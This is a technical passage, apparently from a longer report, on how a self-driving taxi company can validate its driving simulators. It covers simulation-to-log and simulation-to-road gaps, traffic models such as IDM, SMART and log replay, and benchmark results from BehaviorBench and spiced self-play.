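A policy's behavior in a simulated scene is evidence about the road only if a real car in that scene would behave in much the same way. The third leaf of the taxi company's claim tree, simulator validity, therefore needs two comparisons. The *simulation-to-log gap* is any difference between simulated driving and the recorded driving from which engineers built the simulation. The gap between simulation and road is the difference between the simulator's predictions and the actual behavior of the company's own taxi.

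A simulator can match its logs perfectly and still differ from real driving. If the tracking software placed a parked van 30 cm too far to the left in the log, the simulated van will be in the same wrong place. Waymo's cars recorded the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), so a perfect match with it gives no information about the brakes on another company's taxis. Comparing simulation with logs is still useful because it needs only a computer and catches mistakes that would otherwise waste days on a test track.

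*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, explains that a gap between simulation and reality can mislead in two directions. If the simulator is easier than real driving, it creates false confidence, because failures that would happen on the road never appear. A simulator that is too hard creates false alarms, and engineers then fix defects that exist only in simulation. False confidence is the greater danger for a safety case, but false alarms also do some harm, since retraining a policy to avoid imaginary hazards may make it worse around real ones.

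Leaving aside how other road users behave, the gaps have six main sources.

| Source | Sign of it when compared with the log | Sign of it on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle dynamics | Replayed actions drift away from the recorded path | The car stops later or turns wider than in simulation |
| Errors in recorded tracks | Recorded drives register as collisions or impossible motion | Real clearances differ from simulated ones |
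| Perfect perception | None, because the policy receives the log's own tracks | The car reacts late to objects that it detects late |
| Missing map features | Recorded drivers slow down or stop for no visible reason | The policy breaks rules that its map never held |
| Delay | Usually none, because engineers infer the actions from the motion | The brakes take hold several metres further on |
| Episode length | Short windows hide slow drift | Errors build up over minutes |

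### Replaying recorded actions

To measure drift, an engineer uses the simulator's vehicle model to work out the acceleration and steering that would carry the car from each recorded position to the next. The engineer then places the simulated car at the recorded start, applies the whole sequence without correction, and measures its distance from the recorded path after each second. If the acceleration is wrong by a constant amount $\varepsilon$, the position error after time $t$ is

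$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon\,t^2,$$

so an error of 0.1 m/s² displaces the car by 5 cm after one second and by 3.2 metres after eight. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns in general terms that even minor inaccuracies in a model can propagate and change a simulation's outcome significantly.

Rounding accelerations to a fixed set of values is one cause of drift. Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 policy can choose only seven accelerations. If these were 1 m/s² apart, the nearest one could be wrong by 0.5 m/s², and a car that repeated this error in the same direction would be 16 metres off after eight seconds. Choosing each action based on the simulated car's current position corrects most of the error, so the engineer should report the drift with and without this correction.

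Low drift shows that the vehicle model can produce the recorded motion, but not that a given brake command would produce it in a real car, because the engineer inferred the commands with the same model. To test that, the company needs logs from its own taxis that include the pedal and steering commands. Topan and colleagues recommend a "log-to-sim consistency check", in which engineers rerun a real drive in simulation with the same vehicle build, software version and sensor inputs, and treat any divergence as a measure of the simulator's realism gap. They advise repeating the check as the simulator and the vehicle software change, and tracking the gap separately for each safety claim. Nvidia sells simulation tools, but the check works with any simulator.

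### When recorded drives fail the test

Engineers can also check the simulator without a vehicle model by replaying the ego vehicle's recorded path and evaluating the drive with the simulator's own rules. Since WOMD contains almost no real crashes, nearly every collision the simulator reports must come from an error in the tracks, the map or the rules.

Charraut and colleagues ran this check on WOMD in V-Max. The table compares the recorded drives with the best policy they trained, which used the reinforcement-learning algorithm SAC rather than PPO.

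| Share of WOMD scenes | Recorded drive | SAC policy |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.56% | 1.74% |
| Departure from the road | 0.75% | 0.74% |
| Red-light violation | 0.61% | 0.09% |
| None of these | 98.06% | 97.44% |

Charraut and colleagues attribute all the failures in the recorded drives to data errors, although a few of the red-light violations may be real. They treat the recorded result as an upper bound for any policy, but the SAC policy has already beaten it on red lights. The recorded result is better understood as the benchmark's own error rate. The policy leaves the road about as often as the recordings do, which could mean that it never really leaves the road, or that its real departures are about as common as the false ones in the recordings. The totals are consistent with both. Subtracting the recordings' total from the policy's doesn't isolate the real departures either, because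 the policy takes a different path and may miss one misplaced road edge and touch another.

This error rate is very high for a safety case. V-Max simulates eight seconds of each scene, so 0.56% means one false collision every 24 minutes, or about every 12 km at 30 km/h, while American drivers have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The rate also differs between simulators. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya replayed recorded WOMD trips in their own set-up, the average cost was 0.16, which implies about eight violations per 100 trips if the program counted each violation once.

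The company should therefore list every scene in which the recorded drive fails and have people watch each one. These reviewers can repair a misplaced box or road edge and remove any scene they cannot repair. The company should publish the policy's collision rate with and without the removed scenes. It should not discard all the failing scenes automatically, because tracking errors are probably most common where road users block one another from view, and an assessor particularly wants to keep those crowded scenes.

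Recorded motion can also be physically impossible. The engineer computes the acceleration and turning radius at each step and flags whatever a car could not do, such as cornering at well over 8 m/s², roughly the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. This calculation magnifies small errors in the tracks. When Charraut and colleagues applied nuPlan's comfort limits, only 40% of the recorded drives passed. Removing jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from the metric raised the pass rate to 82%, which they still consider too low. With samples a tenth of a second apart, a random error of just 0.1 m/s in each recorded speed creates an apparent jerk of about 24 m/s³, far more than passengers feel in ordinary driving. Simulated motion has no tracking noise, so a policy could appear smoother than human drivers on this kind of metric even if it is not.

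### Map features, signals and episode length

Charraut and colleagues report that WOMD has no speed limits, so they inferred a limit for each scene. They assumed 70 mph on highways, and elsewhere used the lowest of 25, 35, 45 and 70 mph that the recorded driver had not exceeded. This method makes human compliance nearly perfect by construction, and if the driver did 36 mph on a 35 mph street, it raises the policy's limit to 45. The taxi company should use its own city's posted limits.

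Signal data may cause a larger gap. A policy that Charraut and colleagues trained on WOMD drove 97.3% of WOMD scenes without a failure but only 87.7% of nuPlan scenes in the same simulator. Collisions and road departures account for at most 4.6 of the 12.3 percentage points of failures on nuPlan, so red-light violations, which are rare on WOMD, must account for at least 7.7. The policy may really run more red lights on unfamiliar streets, or the two datasets may record signals and stop lines differently. Running nuPlan's recorded drives through the same red-light check would help distinguish these explanations.

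The company can test whether the episodes are long enough by counting the policy's collisions in each second of the episode. If collisions are more frequent in second 8 than in second 2, an hourly rate extrapolated from these scenes will be too low. The company can use the 20-second WOMD segments to check whether the collision rate then levels off.

### Perception errors and delay

V-Max has two options for making the policy's observations less perfect: vehicles can hide one another, and noise can blur what the policy observes.

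Charraut and colleagues tested robustness by adding random shifts to the car's motion, rather than its perception, during the first ten steps. The SAC policy's share of failure-free scenes fell from 97.4% to 94.5%, while an imitation policy's fell from 84.6% to 35.2%. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning helps a car recover from a bad start. The evidence about collisions is weaker, because the SAC policy's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%, a difference of about four of the 294 scenes tested.

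Random noise also understates how long perception errors last. If a perception system missed a pedestrian in 10% of samples and the misses were independent, the chance of it missing the pedestrian in five given consecutive samples would be 1 in 100,000. Real misses tend to come in runs, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one sample is usually still there in the next. The company should therefore drive its taxi around vehicles and dummies that carry precise satellite positioning, record the differences between their true and reported tracks, and replay whole stretches of those errors in simulation. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that a simulated rain test should reproduce the structure of real rain and its effect on perception, because a stated rainfall rate is not enough to judge the test.

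Delay is easier to measure. On a test track, engineers time how long the car takes to respond to a command. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds about four metres to the stopping distance. The engineers can then delay the policy's actions by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds in simulation to find how much delay makes collisions more frequent.

### Dynamics Distillation and the icy track

Most fast simulators move a car with a *bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels that never skid. Sisask and colleagues randomised grip and pedal response to compensate. Gu and colleagues instead tried to copy realistic tyre behaviour from BeamNG.tech into GPUDrive. Training directly in BeamNG.tech ran at about two steps per second, so 150 million steps would have taken more than two years. GPUDrive with the copied dynamics ran about 6,000 steps per second and finished in roughly seven hours.

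The network that models the dynamics makes each prediction from the last 1.2 seconds of motion and commands. PPO trains a controller inside this learned model, and the controller is then transferred back to BeamNG.tech without further training. The controller only follows a planned path, so it does not decide when to yield or overtake.

Gu and colleagues compared three vehicle models: a bicycle model with a learned pedal and steering response, a physics-based model that uses a neural network to estimate its tyre parameters, and a Transformer with no built-in physics.

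| Vehicle model used in training | Prediction error after 0.1 s | Prediction error after 1 s | Average steering change per step on a dry track, as a share of full lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 3.5 cm | 54 cm | 1.8% |
| Physics-based | 1.0 cm | 33 cm | 0.7% |
| Transformer | 0.7 cm | 21 cm | 3.4% |

The Transformer vehicle model had the lowest prediction error, but the controller trained with it steered the most jerkily. Gu and colleagues suspect that the controller learned to exploit small errors in the model's predictions. Selecting a vehicle model by prediction error alone would have led to the wrong choice.

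The harder test used seven ice patches on the track and measured how far the car got before losing control. For this test, the physics-based model had a learned correction for the surface.

| Vehicle model and training surface | Icy turns completed in GPUDrive | Average distance on the icy BeamNG.tech track |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, asphalt only | 18.0% | 40.4% |
| Physics-based, asphalt and ice | 19.5% | 83.4% |
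| Transformer, asphalt only | 27.5% | 19.0% |
| Transformer, asphalt and ice | 39.0% | 58.7% |

Training on ice clearly helped on the track. In GPUDrive, however, it barely changed the physics-based version's score, and the Transformer version scored twice as high. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used different roads, and the Transformer controller held its heading better on the ice. Still, the results are a reason not to choose a controller by its score in the simulator where it was trained.

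Telling the controller which surface it was on made it perform worse. With the physics-based model, the average distance fell from 83.4% to 28.8%, perhaps because the controller relied on the learned model's imperfect representation of ice. Information about sideways motion helped. On the dry track, controllers that received only a single speed value strayed further from the path with every vehicle model, and five times as far with the Transformer. Cornelisse and colleagues' 2025 policy also receives only its speed.

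The experiments did not use a real car. BeamNG.tech supplied both the original dynamics and the final test, so the results show that a fast model can preserve much of what a slow simulator computes. They do not show whether BeamNG.tech's ice resembles real ice.

### How well simulation predicts the road

Published evidence on how well simulators match real driving is limited. A review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites studies in which only some of the failures found in simulation recurred on the physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. One of these studies compared a small-scale car with its digital copy, so its results may not apply to full-size vehicles. Of the 235 studies in the review, 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 61 report more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy, vehicle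 dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those 61 may not show which differences between simulation and reality change a test's result.

There is even less evidence for policies like the taxi company's. Cusumano-Towner et al. and Sisask et al. tested their policies only in simulation, so their results don't provide a figure for converting a simulated collision rate into a real one.

*VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that mixes virtual and physical testing, and judges the platform's credibility by comparing vehicle trajectories across two test modes, using measures that include correlation and size of error. Correlation alone would be a poor guide, because if a simulated car always stopped exactly one metre short of where the real car did, their stopping positions would still correlate perfectly. A safety case needs the size of the error in the quantity that determines whether the car hits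 something, such as its stopping position.

### ISO/PAS 34506

In 2026 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments. It covers three levels: the simulator's performance, its development process, and its use. For the taxi company, performance would include the drift and track measurements. Process would include version control and the handling of known faults. Use would include whether engineers kept to the conditions in which they had validated the simulator. Even an accurate simulator could fail at this level if somebody cited its results for snow without validating it in snow.

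The standard can support the evidence that a manufacturer submits under UN Regulation No. 185, but does not replace the regulation's requirements. The regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A June 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. In their wider discussions of virtual testing, regulators still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility after a May 2026 workshop, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*.

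Learned simulators seem to need further work. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News he hoped the standard would develop to cover the latest simulation methods. A network like Gu and colleagues' has no complete set of equations for an assessor to review, and its errors may be largest in situations that only the new policy encounters. The company could treat each retrained version as a new simulator and check its predictions on drives by the policy itself, as well as on the human driving used to train it.

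### A worked validity argument

Suppose the company wants to cite simulated tests of its taxi stopping and turning at up to 50 km/h. The relevant measure is clearance, the smallest gap between the taxi and anything else during the manoeuvre. The company allows simulated clearance to exceed real clearance by at most 0.5 metres. It then passes a simulated run only if the clearance is more than 0.5 metres, so that the real taxi would still not touch anything if the difference is within this tolerance.

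To check the tolerance, engineers run the same manoeuvre on a track and in simulation, with soft dummies in place of people. They draw the speeds at random from the range they want the tolerance to cover. If the error exceeded the tolerance in at least 5% of runs, the chance of 59 runs all staying within it would be at most $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.8%. Fifty-nine paired runs within the tolerance therefore give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs exceed it. The results below are invented.

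| Manoeuvre | Speeds tested | Pairs | Pairs over the tolerance | What the company may cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for an obstacle, dry road | 10–50 km/h | 59 | 0 | The whole range |
| Stop for an obstacle, wet road | 10–50 km/h | 59 | 4, all above 40 km/h | Nothing yet |
| Turn right beside a cyclist, dry road | 10–25 km/h | 59 | 0 | Up to 25 km/h |
| Swerve round an obstacle | None | 0 | – | Nothing |

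If the company keeps only the wet-road results below 40 km/h, it needs 59 new pairs from that range, because it would have chosen the limit after seeing the speeds at which failures occurred. It could also correct the simulator's wet braking and repeat the full test.

Engineers should also run some pairs with fixed brake commands, because a policy that brakes harder when the gap closes too fast can hide an error in the vehicle model. If the simulated brakes deliver 6 m/s² and the real ones 5.5 m/s², the stopping distances differ by 0.37 metres at 25 km/h and 1.46 metres at 50 km/h. The error exceeds the tolerance above about 29 km/h, so a simulator that looks accurate in slow tests may be too inaccurate to cite as evidence at higher speeds.

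This argument alone also cannot support a claim about very rare collisions, because the simulator could still be wrong by more than the tolerance in almost one run in twenty. Changing the tyres, brakes or simulator version means repeating the affected pairs.

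## Testing against traffic that reacts

The soft dummies on a test track do not react to the taxi. Other drivers brake for it, cut in front of it or let it go first. Even a simulator with perfect brakes and tyres therefore gives a wrong collision rate if its drivers behave unlike real ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested one PPO policy in the same 1,000 scenes with different traffic. At-fault collisions, which are those the benchmark's rules attribute to the ego vehicle, occurred in 0.5% of scenes when copies of the policy drove the other cars, 4.0% with IDM traffic and 21.2% with log replay.

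### The bias in each kind of traffic

Log replay can overstate or understate the risk of collision. Replayed cars can run into a taxi that slows down because they don't react to it. But the recorded drivers also made room for the original vehicle, and in replay they leave the same gap at the same moment whatever the taxi does. A policy can learn to rely on this. In a 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies had at-fault collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, but in 0.8–1.2% of tests where copies of the policy controlled every vehicle.

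In self-play, a driving habit can work just because every vehicle shares it. If the policy squeezes through narrow gaps and relies on the oncoming car to swerve, it does, because the same network drives both cars. A simple reward for arriving safely doesn't rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

IDM vehicles are predictable and mostly cooperative, but they can still surprise a self-play policy, since they never steer out of its way.

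Learned traffic models imitate recordings. SMART, one of the best known, predicts the next half-second of each vehicle's motion by selecting from a fixed set of short movements. Its training data, WOMD, has too few short headways and hard stops, so SMART probably produces too few tailgaters. Some developers deliberately add to this skew by discarding simulated futures that contain collisions. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes entries that do this, and objects that distracted drivers exist. Discarding collisions after simulation can also remove those that the ego vehicle caused.

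Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, have the opposite worry, that imitation may perpetuate unsafe human driving. They give the example of a simulated car that turns left into the path of an oncoming one. After they fine-tuned their own model with a penalty for collisions, the turning car yielded. This is a doubtful improvement for a safety test, because the taxi will meet drivers who misjudge left turns.

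### What the IDM formula assumes

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It computes a vehicle's acceleration as

$$a \,-\, a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \,-\, a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad \text{where}\quad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the rate at which the gap closes. The desired gap $s^*$ combines a minimum distance $s_0$, a time headway $T$ and an allowance for closing speed. The other constants are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$ and an exponent $\delta$, usually 4. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the vehicle accelerates until it reaches $v_0$.

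*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* sets the IDM parameters to $v_0 = 15$ m/s, $s_0 = 1$ m, $T = 1.5$ s, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 2$ m/s². With these values, an IDM car at 10 m/s settles about 18 metres behind a leader at the same speed. If a taxi merges eight metres ahead at the same speed, the IDM car brakes at 3.2 m/s². If the taxi is doing 5 m/s, the formula gives a braking rate of 17 m/s², twice what tyres can deliver, although 1.6 m/s² would avoid contact.

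This overreaction is intentional because Treiber and colleagues wanted a model free of collisions. The squared term makes drivers brake harder than necessary in an emergency, and the formula includes no reaction time. A policy that cuts in too closely may therefore avoid a collision in IDM traffic that it would have had with a human driver. A simulator can cap the braking, and a test report should state whether it does.

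### How Waymo's challenge scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public contest for simulated road users. Entrants receive 1.1 seconds of a WOMD scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The evaluator then takes nine measurements of each road user: speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration, distance to the nearest object, collisions, time to collision, distance to the road edge, and road departures. For each measurement it builds a histogram of the simulated values and checks how probable the recorded values are under it:

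$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log \hat p(x_t)\right)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the recorded value at step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps with a valid recording, and $\hat p(x_t)$ is the share of simulated values in the same histogram bin. The final score is a weighted average of the nine results. Collisions and road departures count double because they are safety-critical failures, which is the reason *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives for collisions.

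Even a perfect copy of the recording scores below 1, because the histogram pools all the time steps. If a car spends half the window at 5 m/s and half at 10 m/s, each speed gets a probability of only 0.5. In 2023 the recordings scored 0.722. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports a score of 0.80 for the recordings in its own test scenes, using the 2024 version of the metrics, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In those scenes, random motion scored 0.41, PPO traffic 0.64, IDM 0.67 and SMART 0.74.

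A traffic model with a high score may still be unsuitable for testing a new policy. The recordings contain only people's reactions to what the original vehicle did, so the score doesn't directly measure how the traffic would react if the vehicle drove differently. Entrants also supply the ego vehicle's driving, and *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* suggests testing entries with a driving policy that the entrants don't control. The challenge's rules leave out anyone who appears after the simulation starts, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van.

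*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) points out that the official evaluation favours road users with long, valid tracks, so it adds rates of abnormal events for all moving road users. This seems worthwhile, because a model can score well on realism and still drive badly. In tests by Cornelisse and colleagues, the best SMART model had the highest realism score, but 6.1% of its vehicles collided when it controlled all of them. The score also hardly distinguishes the leading models, three of which are listed by Wang and colleagues at between 0.7684 and 0.7688.

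### BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench, the benchmark that *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced in May 2026, runs each driving policy against several kinds of traffic. Its developers wanted scenes in which a policy has to deal with other drivers, so they gave every scene in WOMD's validation set an interactivity score:

$$S_{\text{int}} = \lambda_{\text{lane}}\sum_i w_i \min\left(\frac{c_i}{\tau_i},\,1\right)$$

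Each $c_i$ is a measurement of the recorded scene, $w_i$ is its weight, and $\tau_i$ is the value at which it earns full marks.

| Measurement | Weight | Full marks at |
|---|---|---|
| Road users whose paths cross the ego vehicle's path | 0.30 | 4 |
| Time steps with a time to collision below 3 seconds | 0.20 | 60 |
| Changes in acceleration, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 60 |
| Changes in steering, weighted by closeness to others | 0.15 | 0.1 |
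| Road users within 40 metres at the start | 0.10 | 10 |
| Distance to the goal | 0.10 | 100 m |

The multiplier $\lambda_{\text{lane}}$ is 1 if the route needs a turn or a lane change and 0.5 otherwise, so a scene on a straight road can score at most 0.5, however dangerous it is. The 1,000 highest-scoring scenes form the Interactive1k test set, and another 1,000 drawn at random form Random1k. Interactive1k is therefore a good test of merging and turning but probably has few cars that brake suddenly in the lane ahead.

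A policy scores zero for a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score depends on alignment with the lane (50%), keeping to the centre (30%) and comfort (20%). The traffic includes IDM, SMART, log replay, copies of the PPO policy and three driving styles produced by a single network that takes its reward weights as inputs. These are the results on Interactive1k for the PPO policy and for a hybrid of PPO and a rule-based planner.

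| Traffic | PPO: score | PPO: at-fault collisions | PPO: goals reached | Hybrid: score | Hybrid: at-fault collisions | Hybrid: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO copies | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 59.4 | 0.9% | 84.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 64.0 | 0.2% | 82.4% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% | 61.1 | 1.1% | 81.0% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% | 47.6 | 1.7% | 67.2% |
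| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 54.1 | 2.9% | 75.4% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 48.5 | 0.5% | 66.7% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 41.7 | 14.6% | 57.3% |

The PPO policy caused over six times as many collisions in cautious traffic as in aggressive traffic. The aggressive drivers have a low collision penalty, much like the policy's own, so their behaviour was probably the most familiar to it. The policy seems to have more difficulty with unfamiliar behaviour than with aggressive behaviour. A developer who tested it only with aggressive drivers would have missed this problem.

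Random1k showed the same pattern at lower rates, with at-fault collisions in 0.3% of scenes among PPO copies, 1.4% with IDM and 9.5% with log replay. BehaviorBench has no traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded paths even when the vehicles react.

### Why lane following does well on nuPlan

Val14, the most widely used nuPlan test set, has 1,118 scenes, mostly of basic driving. A rule-based planner called PDM (Predictive Driver Model) scores 92.1 out of 100 on it, compared with 67.2 for the PPO policy. At each step, PDM uses IDM to generate 15 plans for following the lane at different target speeds. It checks each plan against the other vehicles' projected motion over the next four seconds, with their speed and direction held constant, and follows the best one. PDM cannot change lanes, but Val14 seldom requires that, and the IDM traffic's behavior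 largely matches PDM's projections.

On Interactive1k, PDM reached only 21% to 31% of its goals, whether the surrounding traffic was replayed or controlled by IDM, SMART or PPO. It caused few collisions, partly because it often waited. A high Val14 score is therefore reasonable evidence that a policy can follow a lane competently, but very weak evidence that it can negotiate a merge.

The hybrid planner uses PDM until all 15 of its options fail. It then takes the PPO policy's eight most probable actions, simulates each for one second and picks the best. In IDM traffic this cut at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5%, but the share of goals reached fell from 80% to 67%. The hybrid's scores are somewhat inflated because it chooses among the PPO actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula. The fall in collisions is more persuasive, although the hybrid left the road more often than plain PPO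 in all three styles of traffic (2.8% against 0.3% with aggressive drivers).

### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to change the policy's habits during training by adding a pinch of human driving to self-play, a method they call *spiced self-play*. They first train a network, the anchor, to imitate recorded driving, and then freeze it. A second network learns by PPO in self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, with an added penalty for differing from the anchor:

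$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_o\left[\sum_a \tau(a\mid o)\,\log\frac{\tau(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}\right]$$

Training lowers this total. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, $\tau$ is the anchor, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\lambda$ is fixed at 0.075. The sum over actions is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two networks give every action the same probability. Suppose that at a junction the anchor gives waiting a probability of 0.9 and going 0.1, while the policy gives waiting 0.1 and going 0.9. The divergence is then 1.76, and it falls to 0.37 if the policy changes to 0.5 for each. The average covers the situations that the policy itself gets into, including many that no recorded driver met.

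With 30 minutes of data, the anchor completed only 37% of its replay tests without colliding or leaving the road. The policies trained with it did far better on 10,000 held-out scenes.

| Human data | Self-play: collisions | Replay: all collisions | Replay: at-fault collisions | Replay: road departures | Replay: clean trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.0% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
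| 30 minutes | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of data, made up of 200 short recordings, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. It also made the remaining collisions less severe, and the share that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from 23% to 2%. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725.

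However, the share of clean trips barely changed. Road departures more than doubled, and collisions in which the policy was not at fault under the rules rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. The fall in total collisions from 2.7% to 2.0% is more relevant to a claim about all injuries, but the reported margins of error for the two figures overlap.

Some of the "human" driving data may also have come from software. Cornelisse and colleagues used only the recording car's track and describe it as expert manual driving, although Waymo's software drove some of the recorded trips. This matters little for the collision rates, but it weakens the claim that the policy learned human conventions.

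They also varied the number of scenes used for self-play, keeping the anchor fixed. The table gives at-fault collision rates on a harder test, the 200 held-out scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often.

| Training scenes | Replay, no human data | Replay, 30 minutes | IDM, no human data | IDM, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
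| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Human data could not make up for a lack of varied scenes, but the benefit of more scenes levelled off after 10,000. With 50,000 scenes, human data helped more against replay than against IDM, and three hours of it left the IDM rate almost unchanged at 3.6%. The policies may have adapted specifically to WOMD drivers. Each policy drove each scene ten times, and the published margins appear to treat these runs as 2,000 independent tests, so small differences in the table are less certain than they look.

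### Does at-fault scoring correct the bias?

Counting only at-fault collisions is meant to exclude those that replay causes artificially. Cornelisse and colleagues count a collision as at-fault if the other vehicle is in front of the policy's vehicle at impact and the policy's vehicle is moving towards it. BehaviorBench follows nuPlan's rules, which also count side and rear contacts during a lane change and any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. Under those rules, the policy's vehicle is otherwise not at fault when stationary. The definitions differ too much for the two studies' at-fault collision rates to be comparable.

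At-fault scoring excludes the simplest artefact, in which a replayed car runs into the taxi from behind. It doesn't exclude collisions caused by a replayed car cutting in sharply, because the taxi then hits something in front of it and is scored as at fault. Cornelisse and colleagues saw cut-ins that no physically possible response could have kept from ending in contact. The 21.2% rate in BehaviorBench is what remains after the at-fault rules are applied, so it probably still includes many such cases.

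The rules can also excuse bad driving. Neither definition considers who had right of way. If a taxi turns left across an oncoming car and that car hits its side, both will usually treat the taxi as blameless, though a police officer would blame it. A taxi that is hit after stopping in the middle of a junction is also blameless. BehaviorBench's results could include many such cases. In IDM traffic, the PPO policy reached 80.2% of its goals, caused collisions in 4.0% of scenes and left the road in 0.4%. In the other 15.4%, it either had a collision that the rules excused or ran out of time, and the published results do not separate the two.

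Excused collisions might have risen for spiced self-play because replayed cars cannot slow down and so hit the calmer policy. The harder test gives this some support, since excused collisions in IDM traffic fell from 3.8% without human data to 2.8% with 30 minutes of it. But there are no IDM results for the ordinary scenes where the rise occurred.

At-fault rates are useful for finding what to fix but unsuitable as the headline figure, because British law compares the taxi with a careful and competent driver, who avoids many collisions that would have been somebody else's fault. The company should publish all collisions alongside the at-fault ones. For each collision judged not to be the taxi's fault, it can also rerun the last three seconds with earlier braking, steady speed or a small swerve. If one of these changes also avoids the collision when the surrounding traffic reacts, the company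 should count the collision as avoidable.

### A test matrix

The company should run every release in the same scenes with at least these five kinds of traffic. (Traffic built to provoke crashes serves a different purpose, finding failures.)

| Traffic | What a low collision rate supports | What else could explain a high one |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | Training worked, and the company's taxis can share a road with one another | Very little |
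| Log replay | The policy fits into recorded traffic without needing anyone to react | Replayed cars hit a taxi that real drivers would have avoided |
| IDM | The policy copes with steady drivers who keep to their lane | IDM cars fail to steer round the taxi, or swerve where their path does |
| A learned model such as SMART | The policy copes with ordinary drivers like those in the recordings | The simulated drivers make mistakes that people don't |
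| Cautious, normal and aggressive styles | The result does not depend on one temperament | Some of the styles resemble no human driver |

Averaging the PPO policy's at-fault rates with its own copies, IDM, SMART and log replay would be a mistake, because the 7.6% average describes none of them. The 0.5% rate with copies supports a claim only about a road full of the company's own taxis. IDM and SMART work in very different ways, so the similar rates with them, 4.0% and 4.6%, are better evidence that the policy has a real weakness with unfamiliar drivers. The log replay rate can't be interpreted without a video review.

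If a policy fails only in replay, and the videos show cars driving into it from behind, the company can reasonably attribute most of the excess failures to the traffic model. If it fails only with cautious drivers, it has probably learned to rely on others going first, and it needs training with a wider variety of drivers. Even if the failure rate is low with every traffic model, the company should look for faults that the models share. In BehaviorBench, for example, all the traffic starts from WOMD scenes and none of it obeys traffic lights.

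The comparison works only if some of the traffic is new to the policy. BehaviorBench lets developers mix IDM and replayed vehicles into training. This may well improve the policy, but tests against those two kinds of traffic then no longer measure how it handles unfamiliar drivers. Developers should keep at least one traffic model out of both training and tuning.

The company can also check the traffic models once its taxis are driving with a safety driver. Each time a taxi merges in front of another car, engineers can record how soon and how hard its driver brakes, then run the same merge with each model. In the earlier example, the taxi merged at 5 m/s eight metres ahead of a car doing 10 m/s. An IDM car starts braking at once, when braking at 1.6 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. A person who takes one second to react has only three metres left and must brake at 4.2 m/s².

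## Searching for rare failures

A policy can do well in all five kinds of traffic and still have a fault that ordinary driving seldom exposes, such as mishandling one cut-in in 50,000. The company can look for such faults by making recorded scenes more dangerous until the policy fails. This method shows what can go wrong but not how often. The main difficulty is that the program controlling the other cars will make even an excellent driver crash if it has enough freedom.

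### Four ways to make a recorded scene dangerous

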